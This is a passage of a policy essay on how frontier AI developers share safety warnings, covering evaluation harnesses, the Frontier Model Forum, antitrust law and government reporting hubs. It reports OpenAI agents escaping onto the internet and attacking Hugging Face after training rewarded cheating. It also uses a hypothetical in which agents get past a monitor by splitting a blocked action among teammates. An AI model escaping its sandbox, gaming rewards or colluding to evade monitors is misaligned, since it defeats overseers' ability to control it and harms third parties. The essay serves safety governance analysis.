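Even if a test stays secret and has no bugs, it may not be equally fair to every model, because developers build their models to work with particular software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of the work so that the model could keep track of them. Testing with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model's ability. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI left out one type of test because the two companies' models receive instructions in different formats.

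Choosing a common harness can therefore favor one company. OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as an example of a harness for comparing developers' coding agents. Anyone can inspect its code, but OpenAI's models have probably had more training with it than Anthropic's. A neutral harness such as Inspect avoids this conflict of interest, although it may also suit some models better than others.

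Evaluators could run each model once in a common harness with a fixed budget, and again in the setup its developer considers best. The first score would allow comparisons between companies, while the second would better indicate what the model can do. For the decoy-server test, the second run matters more, because the agent may need its usual tools to reach someone else's machine.

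## Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a group for exchanging safety warnings. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already belonged to it when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May 2026, but Anthropic began searching its own records only in July, after OpenAI publicly announced the Hugging Face attack.

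The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit founded in 2023. It doesn't lobby. According to its *Our mission*, members fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board. Member companies therefore control the organization that might have to press them for a warning. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are not members.

### What the agreement covers

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

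- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and who is behind those attempts
- capabilities of concern, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and "model autonomy"

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum may take part in its information sharing. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. All are limited to safety and security, and they include evaluations, safeguards and plans for responding to incidents. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. It also planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

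The Forum has not published the agreement itself. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) found very few public details of how the sharing works. The Forum's later descriptions don't explain whether a member ever has to share anything, how quickly, whether it can stay anonymous, or what happens if it misuses a rival's information. They also omit the number of warnings, so outsiders can't check the Forum's view that the first year went well.

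The best-documented use of the channel is to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum for this purpose. Information about distillation is about the easiest for competitors to share, because all three are victims and none has to admit a mistake.

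An agent that escapes its sandbox would probably fit under model autonomy. But the Forum has made no known public statement about the 2026 incidents, and nothing public shows that it circulated a warning about them, though it might have done so privately. If a warning did reach Anthropic before July 21, it evidently didn't prompt the search that OpenAI's public announcement did.

The channel could not have helped in May, because the OpenAI leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know what one of their teams had seen. But on July 6, OpenAI told a software vendor about the flaw its agents had used, and it could also have told the other five Forum members about the agents. That would have warned Anthropic 17 days before it started looking.

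### What a warning gives away

The Forum's brief acknowledges that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. The competitive problem remains even if nobody sues, because a member can learn from its rivals without sharing anything itself.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, trains its agents in teams of 40 and rewards each team for the work it completes. Its next model, still secret, can work on one project for nine days. During a test, a monitor stops an agent from doing something outside its task. The agent then divides the blocked action among its teammates, and the monitor misses this because it checks each agent's record separately. This happens in 6 of 400 test runs.

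A full report would reveal to rivals a training method, the existence of an unreleased model and a weakness an attacker could use. Larkfield can leave much of this out.

| Subject | What Larkfield could remove | What another developer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Team size and reward formula | Training rewarded the agents as a group |
| Unreleased model | Its name, release date and nine-day limit | The behavior appeared only in runs longer than a day |
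| Monitor | Its supplier, instructions and alarm settings | It read each agent's record separately |
| Behavior | The files and systems in the test | A blocked agent passed parts of the job to others |
| Frequency | Nothing | 6 of 400 runs |

The rest would fit in a short paragraph. The frequency is easy to leave out, but it matters because, at that rate, a developer that stopped after 20 runs would have only a 26 percent chance of seeing the behavior and might conclude that its own models were fine.

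Larkfield has a difficult choice about whether to mention the group reward. If it does, rivals learn that a competitor thinks the method is worth using. If it doesn't, rivals can still test for the behavior, but they won't know that their own training may be producing it, so they might only repair the monitor.

The Forum's limits on how members use shared information don't solve this. An engineer who reads that Larkfield rewards agents in groups can't forget it, and Larkfield would struggle to prove that the idea had ended up in another company's product. The permitted purposes include informing how members develop safe models, and the same fact about training can be both a safety lesson and a commercial secret.

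A clean team might help: a small group, often of outside experts, that reads the sensitive material but has no part in its clients' business decisions. The team could privately ask each developer whether it rewards agents in groups, and pass on the full warning only to those that do. Those developers would learn little of commercial value, since they already use the method. This process would take time, though, and few people outside frontier developers understand frontier training well enough to do the job.

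### What competition law forbids

Competitors also have to consider US antitrust (competition) law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output without considering whether they had any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

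Larkfield's shortened warning should be fairly safe legally. It contains no prices, costs or release plans, and every company that reads it still decides for itself what to build and when to sell it. The details Larkfield would remove to protect its secrets are largely the ones that create legal risk. If rivals knew the release date and the nine-day limit, they could slow down or time their own releases to match.

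An agreement to act on the warning together would carry much more antitrust risk. Felstead considers several ways developers might pause after one of them finds a dangerous capability. A company that stops without any understanding with its rivals faces little risk. A contract to stop together could count as an illegal restriction of output. Hiring a common auditor whose findings oblige everyone to stop is also risky, though the companies would have a better argument. Companies don't violate antitrust law by pausing when the law requires it.

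A safety motive is a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect public safety. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that courts may ever accept less competition in exchange for safety. An exchange of safety information is therefore easiest to defend when it barely restrains competition.

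Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions. The agencies began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) notes that they were still focused on enforcing the law against exchanges of competitively sensitive information.

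A group of companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that the department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. A letter makes a federal case much less likely but doesn't rule one out, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue.

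### Protection for cyber threats and a proposed exemption

The law is clearer for cyberattacks because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in force until December 11, lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. If the law lapses, sharing won't automatically become illegal, but the ordinary rules will apply again.

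The 2015 law would cover some of the information from an incident like the Hugging Face attack, such as server addresses, stolen credentials and software flaws, which are ordinary threat information. It is much less clear that the law covers why the agents attacked or how training had rewarded them for cheating. It is similarly unclear whether the law would cover most of Larkfield's report.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced on July 23 by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would add an exemption for AI. The House version comes from Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. According to a summary by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), companies could share information about covered security risks and help one another respond. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action,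 and price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal.

Under an amendment that Latta drafted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026), to receive the protection, a company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for the permitted purposes. It could not exchange price or cost information.

The summary's examples of covered risks are theft, distillation and weaponization of American models by adversaries. Larkfield's agents misbehaved without any adversary, so the bill might not protect a warning about them. The bill would probably do more to stop Chinese companies from copying American models than to spread lessons from incidents.

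Congress has considered an antitrust exemption in other legislation too. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should pass one.

### Whether the fear of antitrust is overstated

According to an article in Just Security, antitrust fears are "currently a central factor" stopping developers from working together on safety, though rivalry also limits cooperation. In June, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clear guidance (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Even the companies exchanging information about distillation were unsure what they could legally share, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by the International Center for Law & Economics.

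Others think the companies exaggerate the antitrust risk. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

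Much of this argument concerns the companies' request for an antitrust exemption broad enough to let them slow AI development together, rather than incident reports. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's attack on that request. A joint slowdown carries serious legal risk, but a warning about a failure mode carries little, and a company can avoid even the question of an agreement by publishing the warning itself. OpenAI took about eight weeks to tell anyone outside the company that its agents had reached the internet. Poor internal communication and embarrassment are better explanations for that delay than antitrust law, which explains it poorly.

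Still, an antitrust case can be expensive even for a company that wins it. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a September lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company of illegally coordinating a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers. Days earlier, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). A cautious lawyer who saw both stories might well advise engineers not to join the next information-sharing call.

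### How a safety exchange could become collusion

The worry about collusion is reasonable too. Larkfield might tell a rival about its nine-day model, and the rival might reply that its own version will be ready in spring and suggest that neither company release anything until both have better monitors. Even if everyone on the call sincerely cares about safety, customers would have to wait for a better product, and neither company would have to fear that the other will release first.

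One of the Chamber's experts warns of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Excluding competitors from the Forum can also hurt them. If the six members learned of a dangerous flaw and told nobody else, a smaller developer could suffer an incident that the members had all avoided.

Members can take some antitrust precautions with little effort. They can keep prices and release plans out of the discussion, have a lawyer present, decide separately how to respond to each warning, and keep records that the antitrust agencies can inspect. They could also admit any developer able to keep the information secure.

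The collusion risk would be greater if the companies wrote their own rules as well. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch a body by early 2027 that would set standards for testing, incident reporting and outside auditors. They are modeling it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and answers to a federal agency. But the AI body would have no government oversight, and nobody has yet explained how it would enforce its standards.

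### A members' club or a government hub

The alternative, which does not exist for frontier AI, is a government hub that receives mandatory reports, removes identifying details and warns every developer that might have the same problem.

| | Members' club, such as the Forum | Government hub |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Potentially hours, if a member decides to warn the others | A legal deadline, plus time for staff to read and edit the report |
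| Trust | Engineers may know one another, but their employers compete | Companies may fear penalties unless the law limits how officials use reports |
| Coverage | Six companies, and only what they volunteer | Every company the law names, including unwilling ones |
| Enforcement | No published penalties | Fines, and power to demand records if the law grants it |
| Public accountability | Unpublished agreement and a board of members' representatives | Legislators and courts can question officials, though most reports stay secret |

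Larkfield could send its warning to a club on the day it understood the problem. Engineers at the other companies could ask questions that afternoon and start testing overnight. A hub with a small staff would struggle to act this quickly, as Services Australia's slow start on OpenAI's warning suggests.

But Larkfield might send the Forum nothing. A government hub with a legal reporting deadline wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill, and officials there could compare reports that each company thought trivial. If three developers each reported that their agents had passed blocked work to one another, officials might be the first to see a common failure mode. A hub also avoids most of the antitrust problem, because a company that reports to the government under a legal duty makes no agreement with its competitors.

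Neither system could hide a company's identity well, but after sending the technical warning privately, a hub could at least delay the public summary or combine several cases in it.

The Frontier Model Forum favors keeping voluntary information sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting. At a NIST workshop in May, it stated that it is not involved in mandatory reporting. In its brief, the Forum argues that near misses are generally better suited to voluntary channels, and that taking part in an exchange shouldn't accidentally create a duty to report. The second point is sound if it means that warning rivals should never itself count as a reportable event. But incidents should not be exempt from mandatory reporting because companies have shared them with each other. Under such an exemption, OpenAI could have told five competitors about its agents without telling the government.

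The first point is weaker because, if reporting near misses stays entirely voluntary, a government will learn about something like OpenAI's message board only when the company chooses to disclose it.

Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new institutions, because people who already trust one another can move faster. That is a good argument for using the Forum to deliver warnings, but a less convincing reason to rely on the Forum to collect them. The nuclear industry divided the work in a similar way between its regulator and INPO. For AI, a hub could receive the mandatory reports, pass urgent technical warnings through the Forum, and send the same warnings directly to developers that aren't members.
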